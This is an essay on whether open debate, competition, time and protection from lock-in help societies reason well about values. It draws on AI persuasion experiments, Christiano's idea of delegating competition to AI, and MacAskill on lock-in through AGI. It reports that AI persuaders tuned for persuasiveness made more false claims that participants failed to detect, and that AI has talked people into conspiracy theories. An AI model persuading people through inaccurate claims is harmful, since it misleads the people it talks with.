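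*The Enigma of Reason* (2017), by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, argues that people are lazy and biased when they produce arguments but more demanding when they judge other people's. In one experiment that Mercier helped to run, people solved logic problems and explained their answers. The experimenters later showed them some of their own explanations as if they came from someone else. Of those who did not notice the trick, more than half rejected their own reasoning, and they did so more often when it was wrong.

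If people generally judge arguments this way, open debate should favour the truth. A true view would have more good arguments for it, and listeners would accept good arguments more often than bad ones. John Stuart Mill defended a cautious version of this view in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that persecution could defeat a truth, but that people would keep rediscovering it until it survived. The experiment supports optimism about debate on logic problems, whose answers anyone can verify. It gives less support to optimism about debate on ethics, where a listener's existing beliefs may be the only standard available.

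The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen is less hopeful. He uses the term "hostile epistemology" for the study of how environments exploit the weaknesses of limited minds. There is too much to know for anyone to check most of it, so everyone relies on shortcuts. For example, when a subject suddenly seems clear, people tend to assume they have thought about it enough. A conspiracy theory can easily provide that feeling because it explains everything at once.

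Vigilance can itself keep people misled. In what Nguyen calls an echo chamber, members learn to distrust everyone outside. The leader may predict that outsiders will attack the group's beliefs, and when they do, the leader seems to have been right. The members are being careful about their sources, as Mercier and Sperber would expect, but they learned whom to trust from the person who is misleading them.

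### Experiments on AI persuasion

Recent experiments test how people respond to an AI persuader that has far more facts at hand than they do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

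When researchers told models only to be as persuasive as possible, people's views moved 8.3 points more than a control group's. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. In one test, a second program chose the most promising of at least twelve replies at each turn, much like a manipulator who tries many arguments. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and slightly less accurate.

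Fact-checks rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate, but the most persuasive methods tended to produce more errors. When researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told another model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people.

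*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. On political questions, AI moved opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public, 5.9 more than professional canvassers, and 4.6 more than elite debaters. The debaters had researched the issues in advance and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. In a separate test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person, and AI raised them by about 21 pence.

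The AI's main advantage seems to have been its speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did.

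Participants were also bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. This favours Nguyen over Mercier and Sperber, though participants had little information to help them judge their partner. They were talking to a stranger with no known track record, and they did not know whether it was a person or a machine. Other studies that Hackenburg and colleagues cite also cast some doubt on the view that open argument favours truth, since AI has talked people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them.

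Five to ten months later, AI's influence on political opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the influence of human persuaders was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the charity test, neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

These experiments concerned government policies and a donation of at most £1, not settled moral convictions. For the 2026 experiments, the debaters had also picked the policies they expected to argue for most persuasively. Someone can also change their mind about a policy without changing their values. A voter who is told that a tax cut would close hospitals may turn against it because she has always cared about the sick. She has been rationally persuaded if the claim is true and misled about hospitals if it is false, but in both cases she still cares about the sick.

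Changing what a person cares about might take much longer than 15 minutes. But someone reflecting for decades would have thousands of conversations, perhaps with the same adviser, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

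## Competition as a threat and as a discipline

People who compete for money, votes or territory have a motive to manipulate one another, and they may be too busy trying to win to ask whether what they are competing for is worth having. Shelter from competition might therefore help them reason about values. But some kinds of bad thinking also make people lose, and people who never suffer the consequences of their mistakes may keep making them.

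### Changes that nobody chose

Competition can decide how people live without changing what anyone thinks is best. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the rise of agriculture as an example. On one common account, early farmers worked harder and ate worse than foragers, but an acre of crops fed more people than an acre of forest. Farmers came to outnumber neighbouring foragers and took over their land, and the foragers could not prevent this by being right that their way of life was better.

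Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. In principle, a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers could prevent one. Assadi finds it hard to see what else would. Forethought counts such a future among its blockers. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) describes versions in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating the kinds of being that people care about.

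Selection can also work on beliefs. Suppose half the managers in an industry sincerely believe their product is good for children, and the other half have doubts. The believers will probably advertise with more enthusiasm and win more customers, so after some years most surviving firms will have sincere managers, even if no manager has lied or learned anything about how the product affects children.

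### Separating the contest from the thinking

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposes to "decouple" deliberation from competition, so that people's conclusions don't depend on who is winning. He uses "deliberation" to mean working out what we want, learning about the world and resolving disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars.

Christiano imagines two rivals, Alice and Bob. They could pause their contest until they have worked out what they want, but he says this would be hard, because they would have to give up both fighting and any economic development that might help one of them later. They could instead compete now and deliberate afterwards, but years of competition would change them. After three decades of running attack advertisements, Alice might no longer care about her original reasons for wanting to win.

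Christiano's alternative is to delegate the competition to AI systems. If Alice and Bob had systems that reliably did what their owners intended, the systems could earn money, fight and keep their owners safe. Alice and Bob could think at their own pace and later tell the systems how to use what they had won. Their own efforts would soon matter so little to the competition that they would lose nothing by leaving it. But if the systems were unreliable, delegation would make things worse, because the future might depend on whichever goals were easiest to give a competitive machine.

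Even reliable systems would not completely separate deliberation from competition. Alice can learn from Bob only if she lets him influence her, and Bob can abuse that influence by leaving things out or playing on her fears. Each also has a reason to become cleverer faster than the other, even if both would rather go slowly. They could deliberate separately for a very long time, but either might come back intending to deceive, and the other could not easily tell. Christiano suggests that they might share details of their histories, or join new communities whose origins both can check. He expects the result to be messy and doubts that full separation is possible.

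Changes in power can also make agreement harder. Alice and Bob would both gladly promise to treat the loser with respect while neither knows who will end up stronger. But if they talk at a comfortable speed while their machines compete at full speed, Alice may learn that she has won before they have agreed on anything, and she then has much less reason to promise. Christiano offers some remedies that he admits are weird. Alice and Bob might quickly agree to hide the result from themselves until they have a better agreement. Or, after winning, Alice might simulate a Bob who believes that he won. If the simulation were accurate enough, she could not tell whether she was the real winner or a character in Bob's simulation of her, which would give her a selfish reason to be generous.

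Decoupling would not be politically neutral either. Limits on advertising hurt people with money to spend on it, and those people may use their current advantage to block the limits.

### Can good values compete?

Delegation protects Alice only if her values do not handicap the system that competes for her. Carlsmith discusses this in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), starting from what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, that people with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with paperclips would both begin by gathering resources, and would behave differently only when they spent them.

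Carlsmith distinguishes failures of this assumption from contests that leave everybody worse off, such as arms races. Both sides in an arms race would prefer smaller arsenals, so an enforceable agreement would help them both. It would not help against what he calls "locusts", imaginary agents that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. An agent that wanted the galaxy for anything else, even to make paperclips, would not copy this strategy.

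Several of Carlsmith's other examples concern moral reflection more directly. An agent who refuses to lie cannot copy a liar's strategy. An agent who stops to ask whether a plan would cause suffering may lose to one who never asks, even if the winner would have been horrified by the answer. Carlsmith includes adequate reflection on the good among the things that intense competition might erode. If he is right, the people who reason most carefully about values could have the least influence.

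Carlsmith is less sure that a world of locusts would be worthless. Locusts would have to build spaceships and keep learning, and consciousness may come with any mind sophisticated enough to model itself. A commenter on his talk guessed that leaving locusts unrestrained would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value, but thought serious precautions would be necessary if attackers had the advantage in space. Carlsmith thinks the best futures require some restraint on competition. He also finds such restraint frightening, because anyone powerful enough to stop locusts from arising could also impose tyranny or stagnation.

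### Do patient values win?

Christiano was more hopeful in an earlier essay, *Why might the future be good?*, where he argued that natural selection favours patience rather than selfishness. People who care about the distant future have a reason to gather resources now, whatever they want that future to be. They may save more than others, raise more children, or work on institutions that will outlast them. If patient people's wealth grows by 3 per cent a year and everyone else's by 2, a patient group that starts with 1 per cent of all wealth will own half of it after about 470 years.

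Christiano thinks this has not happened in the past partly because parents cannot reliably pass on their values, though machines might be able to. He also believes that people's preferences about the far future are mostly altruistic and leave room for further reflection. Wei Dai replied that minds with stable, long-term values might be too inefficient to survive against other designs.

*Should we expect the future to be good?* tests the argument with a model from evolutionary game theory. Let *xᵢ* be the share of the population in group *i*, *fᵢ* the rate at which that group spreads, and *f̄* the average rate for the whole population. Then:

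d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *xᵢ*(*fᵢ* − *f̄*)

A group's share therefore grows whenever the group spreads faster than average. Suppose that patient altruists start as 1 per cent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, while people who care only about the near future spread at a rate of 1. After ten periods, the altruists make up 60 per cent of the population. The result changes if we add a small group of fanatics, who care just as much about the distant future but have terrible plans for it. They start at 0.2 per cent and spread at a rate of 1.8.

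| Periods | Patient altruists | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 10 | 18% | 71% | 12% |
| 15 | 5% | 94% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | under 0.1% |

The altruists rise to a peak of just over 20 per cent and then almost disappear. *Should we expect the future to be good?* concedes that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage for ever, but it seems just as unlikely that altruists would always outgrow every fanatical group. Altruists may cooperate better and hold more accurate beliefs, but they know that they could be wrong, which makes them slower to do anything drastic.

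The growth rates probably depend on the environment too. Fanaticism has tended to spread in times of fear and crisis, so altruists might have the higher growth rate in a safe world and fanatics in a dangerous one. Either way, selection for patience affects how far ahead people plan without determining what they want for the future.

### What shelter might preserve

Christiano admits that competition has been a useful check on deliberation and that the thought of losing it scares him. Under perfect decoupling, what people own would not depend on how well they think. He gives three examples of people this could protect. Alice never wants to think seriously about how to use her resources. Bob's community has such bad habits of argument that it keeps getting facts wrong and reaches insane conclusions about what to do. Charlie is careless, and given enough time will build a dangerous machine or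 go mad. Normally all three would fall behind more sensible people, but decoupling would protect their shares of resources, so everyone else could only wait for them to come to their senses.

Dai asked Christiano whether the problem might be much more general, and perhaps hardly anyone knows how to deliberate well without competitive pressure. Modern standards of argument came largely from the European Enlightenment. They spread by conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to catch up in living standards. Dai suggested that people display beliefs partly as signals, as they do with clothes, so standards of argument may change as randomly as fashions. In the past, groups that happened on effective standards gained influence over the rest, but it is unclear what would stop standards from drifting without competition.

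Christiano answered that he sees little evidence of permanent decline. Insecure property and threats of violence seem to have been essential to many historical cases of decline, and a sheltered world would have less of both. Dai conceded that he had no direct evidence of permanence, which would be hard to get without seeing the far future. He pointed instead to recent decline, including people close to him whom he could not talk out of a conspiracy theory about a US election. But these people lived in a highly competitive society, and Dai thinks that cable news and social media disrupted older standards. Both compete fiercely for attention. His examples are therefore weak evidence that shelter causes decline, though they make it harder to assume that people will recover by themselves.

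The two also disagree about how much is at stake. Dai thinks more than half of the future's potential value could easily be lost through bad deliberation. Christiano guessed that 10 per cent would be lost through errors that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 per cent through harder ones. He thought competition might halve the first loss and do little about the second. On his figures, competition would save about 5 per cent of the potential value, so it would be worth keeping only if it did less damage than that.

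Some critics of the long reflection fear that it would turn into a long stagnation. A tribe with absurd beliefs can become only so dysfunctional before it can no longer catch food, and war and commerce have also rewarded people who understood the world. If a civilisation stopped fighting and growing, ideas would still compete, but they would spread because they were fun to believe, marked people as virtuous or turned doubters into outcasts. Without economic growth, people could also get richer only at one another's expense, so they would have a strong incentive to produce moral arguments that they deserved more.

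The critics cite Japan, which closed itself to most foreign contact for over two centuries and, they say, made no great intellectual advance as a result. This is weak evidence because Japan's rulers also banned Christianity and restricted foreign books, so we can't separate the effects of peace from those of censorship and isolation. The critics also compare universities, where careers depend on the opinions of colleagues, with businesses, which lose money when they are wrong. But the tobacco companies faced plenty of competition, and it gave them a reason to mislead the public about cancer.

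A better argument is that practical work teaches habits that moral philosophers need, such as following a chain of logic and taking objections seriously. This may well be true, but people can have these habits and never apply them to their own conduct. Slave traders kept careful charts and accounts because they lost ships and money when they made errors, and most of them did not conclude that the trade was wrong.

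### Cultures that drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks shelter from competition has already damaged how cultures improve. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares a culture to a car that stays on the road only if the driver can correct the steering faster than the road bends. He argues that cultures stay adaptive if there are enough different cultures, and enough pressure on the failing ones, to keep up with changes in their environment and with their own random drift.

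According to Hanson, the world three hundred years ago had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures. War, famine and disease often destroyed those that went wrong, and neighbours replaced them. Today a single elite culture dominates the world, its heroes are activists who change its norms for reasons unrelated to survival, and cultures rarely die. Firms still compete over technology and business methods, so those continue to improve. Hanson worries about norms that individuals cannot easily change alone, such as how many children people expect to have.

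He regards falling birth rates as the most plausible sign of trouble, and projects that the world's population and economy will shrink and innovation will stop. Small religious groups such as the Amish, who double about every twenty years, would eventually take over. That rate multiplies a group about a thousandfold in two centuries and about 33,000-fold in three. The projection assumes that the group stays insular and keeps having large families as it grows from a tiny minority into most of humanity. That assumption seems doubtful.

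*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view any of this is bad. If the Amish replace a culture that has too few children, selection is working just as Hanson says it should. Hanson replied that people value things about their own culture that would disappear with it, so Romans who liked Roman culture, for example, should have wanted to stop a Christian one from replacing it. This gives people a good reason to care whether their culture survives, but it doesn't support the idea that the surviving culture has better values.

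Hanson suspects that as selection weakens, people are returning to foragers' ways, with more leisure, travel and democracy, and less war, dominance and religion. Many people would call at least some of this moral progress. Buchanan and Powell think people can extend their sympathies once they escape harsh conditions, while Hanson thinks the escape lets a culture drift. Both could be right about the psychology. Hanson mentions that a return of poverty, war and disease might restore selection, though it would do severe harm. Someone who wanted correct values rather than lasting ones would have little reason to consider it.

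### Which errors lose wars?

Selection corrects factual errors best when the people who make them suffer the consequences. In 1905, rebels in German East Africa went into battle believing that a sacred water would make bullets harmless. The belief may have given them courage, but they could not hold it for long under machine-gun fire. The rebels also believed that German rule was unjust. Their defeat in the war was strong evidence that the water did not protect them, but it had no bearing on whether German rule was just.

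A country that believes the suffering of chickens does not matter gets cheaper meat, and one that rejects this belief pays more for food or eats something else. If the belief is false, nearly all the harm falls on the chickens, who can't fight back or leave. Competition between countries will then do nothing to correct the belief and may help it spread.

We can state the difference more generally. Let *b* be what a group gains from a belief, *c* what the belief costs the group, and *d* what it costs outsiders who cannot respond. The belief helps the group to compete if *b* > *c*. If everyone's interests count equally, it does more harm than good if *b* < *c* + *d*. Competition will therefore favour a harmful belief whenever:

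*c* < *b* < *c* + *d*

The belief about the water fails because *c* is enormous. The belief about chickens can succeed however large *d* is, because *d* doesn't affect whether the group wins.

Victims can sometimes change this, as when workers strike or a colony revolts. The people responsible then bear some of the harm, which moves it from *d* to *c*, and competition can push a society to treat the victims better. But this pressure is proportional to the victims' power, so it does least for animals, young children and people not yet born.

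Powerful groups can also change the beliefs of weaker ones directly. Forethought mentions that many countries abolished slave trading and slavery under British pressure. It also says that the Mormon Church, after years of pressure from the US government, announced in 1890 that God had forbidden polygamy, and that most Mormons now disapprove of it. In each case the stronger side's values prevailed because that side was stronger, though someone may welcome both changes. Similar pressure might have worked just as well if Britain had wanted to spread slavery.

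### Rivalry within limits

Societies may be able to get some of the benefits of competition without its worst forms. Christiano suggests that states could compete to be good places to live instead of fighting wars. Residents would notice if their hospitals were worse than those across the border, and a government that believed nonsense about medicine would lose residents and tax revenue.

MacAskill has proposed something similar for the long reflection. He would like a variety of societies with fairly free movement between them, because someone's choice to move is some evidence that the new society is better for them. He would also stop any society from becoming strong enough to conquer the rest, perhaps by limiting its population. Critics point out that such a limit could close the borders of the places people most want to enter. Migration can also make a society look better than it is if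 that society depends on others. If one country raises many children and another raises none but is slightly more pleasant, people will move to the second, even though it could not last without the first.

The right to leave protects people from some bad ideas about how to treat them. It gives less protection to anyone who cannot move, such as farmed chickens. A country might attract immigrants partly because treating chickens badly keeps its food cheap.

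Christiano also considers temporary restrictions on what people may do, relaxed once they have shown reasonably high competence. He is particularly inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment, since a person who is talked into a foolish view might otherwise use a machine to make it permanent. Testing whether people can forecast the results of their actions is fairly straightforward, but testing whether they are competent judges of value is harder because the examiners would first need to defend their own values. Protection could also last longer than it is needed. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, Hanson warns that people would get used to a static world of discussion and come to think it ideal, and that if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* traces his opposition to a difference in values,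 since he does not aim at a future that is good by present human standards. But people who do aim at such a future have just as much reason to worry that a small group could prevent the reflection from ending.

Reasoners could also learn from competition without letting it determine their values. Christiano thinks that careful people would look for choices that would make them lose in a harsher world, and ask whether they still endorse those choices. Bob's community might change its habits after discovering that it would lose because it ignores evidence, but a community that discovered it would lose because it refuses to keep chickens in cages might still refuse to do so.

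## Time, order and irreversible choices

A community that keeps chickens in cages may only need more time to think about it. More time seems like the least controversial help a reasoner could get, though "more time" can mean several things, and having one doesn't guarantee the others.

Suppose a town council has a month to debate whether to dam a valley. That month is its time to think. If it builds the dam and regrets it, it can restore the valley by removing the dam, but only until the river's fish species, found nowhere else, dies out. The years before that extinction are its time to recover. They help only if the council reconsiders its decision, and a longer debate doesn't delay the extinction if construction has already started.

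### The order of the cases

Philosophers have debated a set of imaginary cases called the trolley problem for decades. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the boxcar's path. Most people accept diverting the boxcar but not pushing the man. One explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means to a good end is worse than causing a death as a foreseen side effect.

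In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave pairs of cases like these to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. People who saw Push first tended to condemn it and then rate Switch as equally bad. People who saw Switch first tended to accept it, but only about half of them then rated Push the same way. The order swayed the philosophers as easily as it swayed the other groups, even philosophers with a doctorate and a competence in ethics.

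The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers endorsed. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62 per cent of those who saw Switch first later endorsed double effect, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw Push first. When the researchers arranged two pairs of cases to push opinion in the same direction, the figures were 70 and 28 per cent. All the philosophers had read all the cases by then, so the groups differed only in reading order.

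In a 2015 follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each rated Switch and either Push or Drop on a seven-point scale. In Drop, someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path.

| Result | Switch first | Switch second |
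|---|---|---|
| All participants who rated Push and Switch the same | 24% | 45% |
| All participants who rated Drop and Switch the same | 46% | 70% |
| Ethics specialists who rated their two cases the same | 26% | 56% |
| Philosophers who endorsed double effect, 2012 | 62% | 46% |
| Philosophers who endorsed double effect, 2015 | 59% | 62% |

The researchers told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case against 49 for the others. They were also less likely to rate the two cases the same (39 per cent against 54 per cent), so the instructions had some effect on their judgments. But the effect of order was no smaller for them. It was also no smaller among philosophers who already knew the trolley problem,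 claimed expertise in it, or said their opinion had been stable beforehand.

Wording also affected philosophers' choices between two responses to a disaster. When the options were described by how many people would "die", 79 per cent took the riskier one, compared with 32 per cent when equivalent options were described by how many would "be saved".

We can infer little from a minute and a half of reflection about what ten years would do. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves find it hard to believe that a philosopher who has written at length about these cases would change sides because of the order in which the cases appear. Someone might also learn something from Push that reasonably changes their view of Switch, although experts already familiar with both cases have less to learn. The effect of order on judgments seems fairly secure, and Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*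 reports that later work has confirmed it.

The evidence about principles is weaker. The 2015 study did not reproduce the order effect on views about the doctrine of double effect, but only 66 philosophers took part in conditions close to the original ones, too few for a fair comparison. It found that 32 per cent of philosophers who had seen Drop called harm done face to face morally better than impersonal harm, compared with 22 per cent of those who had seen Push. So the cases people see may affect their principles even if the order does not.

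### When early judgments shape later ones

If a philosopher's opinion changes with every new ordering of the cases, the errors might cancel out over a lifetime. The errors are more serious if early judgments affect how the philosopher treats later evidence. For example, someone who happens to see Push first might reject double effect, and years later apply that conclusion to bombing in war or the use of painkillers that shorten life. Their final view would then depend on the order in which they happened to see the cases, which is known as path dependence.

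More time can make such a view more stable without making it more accurate. Suppose a woman starts with one argument for each of two moral theories, and the chance that the next argument she accepts will favour a theory equals that theory's share of the arguments she has accepted so far. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. Unlike in a random walk, each theory's share hardly moves after thousands of arguments. But before she starts, every final share is equally likely. The first new argument is equally likely to favour either theory, and the theory it favours has a three in four chance of ending with the majority of her accepted arguments.

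More time helps if the true theory has some advantage. Suppose each argument a reasoner has accepted for the true theory counts double when we work out which side the next one will favour. The true theory is then certain to dominate eventually, and is typically ahead by ten to one after roughly a hundred arguments. If each argument counts only 10 per cent more, the true theory still dominates eventually, but a ten-to-one lead typically takes about a hundred billion arguments. A reasoner in that position would need far more time than anyone has, or some way to give good arguments a larger advantage.

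She could also compare her conclusions with those of someone who read the same books in a different order. If they disagree, they learn that order matters, but not which of them is right. They can only do this while people with different histories are still around to talk to.

### One safe action and one fatal one

Time to think is less useful to someone whose early mistakes can be fatal. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how agents improve with experience, has a precise version of this problem. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent with two actions, *a* and *b*. The agent receives one point for every round in which it takes *a*. If it ever takes *b*, it enters what Kosoy calls a trap, a state in which it receives no more points, whatever it does. A second possible world is identical except that *b* is safe and *a* leads to the trap.

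Before its first action, an agent has no evidence about which world it is in. If it takes *a* with probability *p*, its chance of ruin is 1 − *p* in the first world and *p* in the second, so in at least one of them the chance is a half or more. Over *N* rounds in that world, it should expect to lose at least about *N*/2 points compared with an agent that knew which world it was in. More intelligence would not help, because the agent has no evidence to reason from. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* uses a similar example called HeavenHell, in which the first action determines every later reward.

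Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even after surviving its first move, an agent cannot be both cautious and guaranteed to learn. They consider agents that are certain to end up acting optimally in any world whose workings a computer could calculate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, since an action that looks bad might turn out to be the best one. It will therefore either be destroyed or lose any real opportunity to destroy itself, which for a capable agent would mean losing many other abilities too. The proof assumes that the world never offers close to the maximum reward forever, because an agent that found such a reward could stop exploring.

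*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that an agent in a trap also counts as optimal by this standard, because all its remaining actions are equally bad. A civilisation that had eliminated every alternative to its own values might be in the same position, and could truthfully report that it had found no better option.

Many researchers avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps, so that an agent can always get back from any mistake. For moral learning, this assumption would have to include at least the following:

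- **The world must be recoverable.** Nobody can cause an extinction, establish an unbeatable tyranny, or destroy anything irreplaceable that later generations would have good reason to want.
- **The reasoner must be recoverable.** Nobody can adopt a belief, take a drug or join a creed that removes their ability to change their mind again.
- **The mistake must be noticeable.** Kosoy's agent sees its points stop. A society in a moral trap may think it is in heaven.

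The real world doesn't meet these conditions. Even if it did, recovery would only let the learner do better in future, without undoing the harm. A country may learn from a massacre and never commit another, but the victims are still dead.

People have one advantage over the agent in the example, since they can think about a fatal action for years without taking it. This is the best argument for reflecting before acting. But waiting can also be fatal. A civilisation that spent a century debating whether it was entitled to deflect an asteroid might be destroyed before it reached a decision.

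People also know more than the agent does. The result rules out a guarantee, but someone who is 99 per cent sure that *a* is safe runs only a 1 per cent risk by choosing it. Kosoy shows that an adviser can also help, provided the adviser never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action. The agent acts alone when it is confident that an action is safe, and otherwise lets the adviser choose. In Kosoy's analysis, an agent that plans 10,000 times further ahead needs help only about ten times as often.

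A moral adviser of this kind would need to recognise choices that permanently destroy value, but would not need to know all the correct values. People with very different views might agree that extinction or a global slave state would do this, but they would agree less about other cases. For example, someone who thinks that most wild animals live miserable lives may not think that losing the last wilderness would destroy value.

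### Correction against lock-in

Time therefore helps a society only if the society corrects its errors before it reaches a trap. The most important trap here is lock-in, an event after which nobody can in practice change the society's values or institutions.

As an illustration, suppose that a society has one serious moral error. It corrects errors at a rate *r* per year and becomes locked in at a rate *h* per year. The chance that correction comes first is:

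*r* / (*r* + *h*)

If *r* is 1 per cent and *h* is 0.5 per cent, corrections are twice as common as lock-ins, so the chance that a correction comes first is two thirds. If the society must make five corrections in sequence, the chance that it makes them all before lock-in falls to (2/3)⁵, or about 13 per cent. In the table, *r* stays at 1 per cent and *h* varies. The last column is for a society that can work on all five errors at once.

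| Lock-in rate per year | One correction | Five in sequence | Five at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 3% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 13% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 62% | 80% |
| 0.02% | 98% | 91% | 96% |

The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that both rates stay constant, that neither event affects the chance of the other, that lock-in is final and that corrected errors don't return. All of these assumptions are doubtful. Correcting one error might make the next easier to see, as when arguments against slavery helped people to argue for women's rights, but a society can also return to an error it has abandoned.

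Only the ratio of the rate of correction to the rate of lock-in matters. A society that doubled the speed of everything, including its moral arguments and its dangerous inventions, would have the same chance of reaching correct values before lock-in. It would improve that chance by correcting its errors faster or by making lock-in less likely. Working on several errors at once also helps, but some can't be corrected until others have been. For example, people who don't yet believe that foreigners matter are unlikely to make progress on what they owe to foreigners' distant descendants.

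### How early could lock-in come?

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill argues that events in our lifetimes could settle much of the long-term future. He is replying to people who think the effects of anything we do now, short of causing extinction, will eventually "wash out".

MacAskill uses "lock-in" more broadly, for any event that greatly narrows what could still happen in the long run. If one country came to dominate the world, for example, that could count as lock-in even if its government kept changing, because the range of possible futures would be much smaller than before. A civilisation that discovered the moral truth and would never abandon it would also be locked in, so how bad lock-in is depends on the values it preserves.

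MacAskill's argument starts with why past rulers failed to control the future. They died, could not choose their successors' values, and could not build institutions that would stay loyal to them. New inventions, natural disasters and foreign rivals also upset their plans. MacAskill thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, could remove most of these obstacles. A dominant power could train an AGI to enforce a constitution and keep copies of it in many places. It could also periodically reload the original to check that later versions had not drifted from it.

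Other technologies he describes would affect moral reflection directly. A religious zealot could alter his own mind so that no evidence would shake his faith. Parents or governments could choose the values of the next generation. Longer lives would give individuals more time to think, but they could slow moral change if, as MacAskill suggests, societies improve partly because new people grow up without their elders' convictions. A dictator who lived forever would have unlimited time to reflect but might never have to hear an opposing argument.

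Space could also make early advantages permanent. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely. This would settle who makes the decisions, but the owners could still change their minds, trade systems or give them away.

The turning point might come before any of this technology exists. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, says that short periods of entrenchment can turn into longer ones. For example, a world government that can secure its power for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

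One objection is that history is full of upheaval and almost nothing has lasted. MacAskill answers that a roulette wheel is also unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always ends up in a slot. The comparison shows that past upheaval doesn't prove there will be more, but it doesn't show that society is slowing down. That conclusion depends on his claim that technology will remove the causes of upheaval. But new technology has also created rivals and revolutions, and he expects enormous change while leaders would be trying to secure their power.

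The idea of escape velocity also requires that leaders who succeed at first become much harder to remove each time they extend their power. If each extension succeeds 90 per cent of the time, a government has a 35 per cent chance of still being in power after ten extensions, each twice as long as the last, and that chance keeps falling towards zero. If the chance of failure instead starts at 10 per cent and halves with every extension, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever. Historical purges don't show that leaders become harder to remove in this way. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent III's crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect. Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350, but the Church's own monopoly in western Europe ended two centuries later.

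MacAskill calls lasting lock-in "reasonably likely". He assumes that AGI may well arrive in our lifetimes and cause an explosion of new technology, so anyone who doubts this should expect lock-in later. He estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. This would happen if, for example, there were a one in three chance that everything important is settled by 2100. Spread evenly over 75 years, that is about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate that gave five corrections in sequence a 13 per cent chance.

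### Could a long reflection buy enough time?

Supporters of the long reflection hope to make lock-in much less likely while people work out what matters. Nobody knows precisely how long it should last. Besides Ord's centuries and MacAskill's million years, the EA Forum Wiki lists "perhaps tens of thousands of years" from Hilary Greaves and colleagues, and "thousands or millions of years" from Wei Dai.

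The longer reflection takes, the lower a civilisation must keep its yearly risk. To have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding both extinction and lock-in for 500 years, it would have to keep their combined risk below about one in 4,700 a year. For 10,000 years the limit is about one in 95,000, and for a million years it is about one in 9.5 million. How long reflection needs to last depends on how quickly people correct their errors. If each correction has a 1 per cent chance of happening in a given year, five in sequence take 500 years on average. At a hundredth of that rate, they take 50,000 years.

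*Reflecting on the Long Reflection* questions whether a civilisation could become so safe without already having made momentous and irreversible choices, perhaps including whether to settle space or contact alien civilisations. Settling other planets might protect humanity from a disaster on Earth, but it might also decide who controls most of the universe's resources. The essay also raises the concern that, by the time a civilisation had removed every threat to its survival, it might have become a slave-owning oligarchy spread across the galaxy. The proposal assumes that people can secure their survival first and decide what kind of society to live in afterwards.

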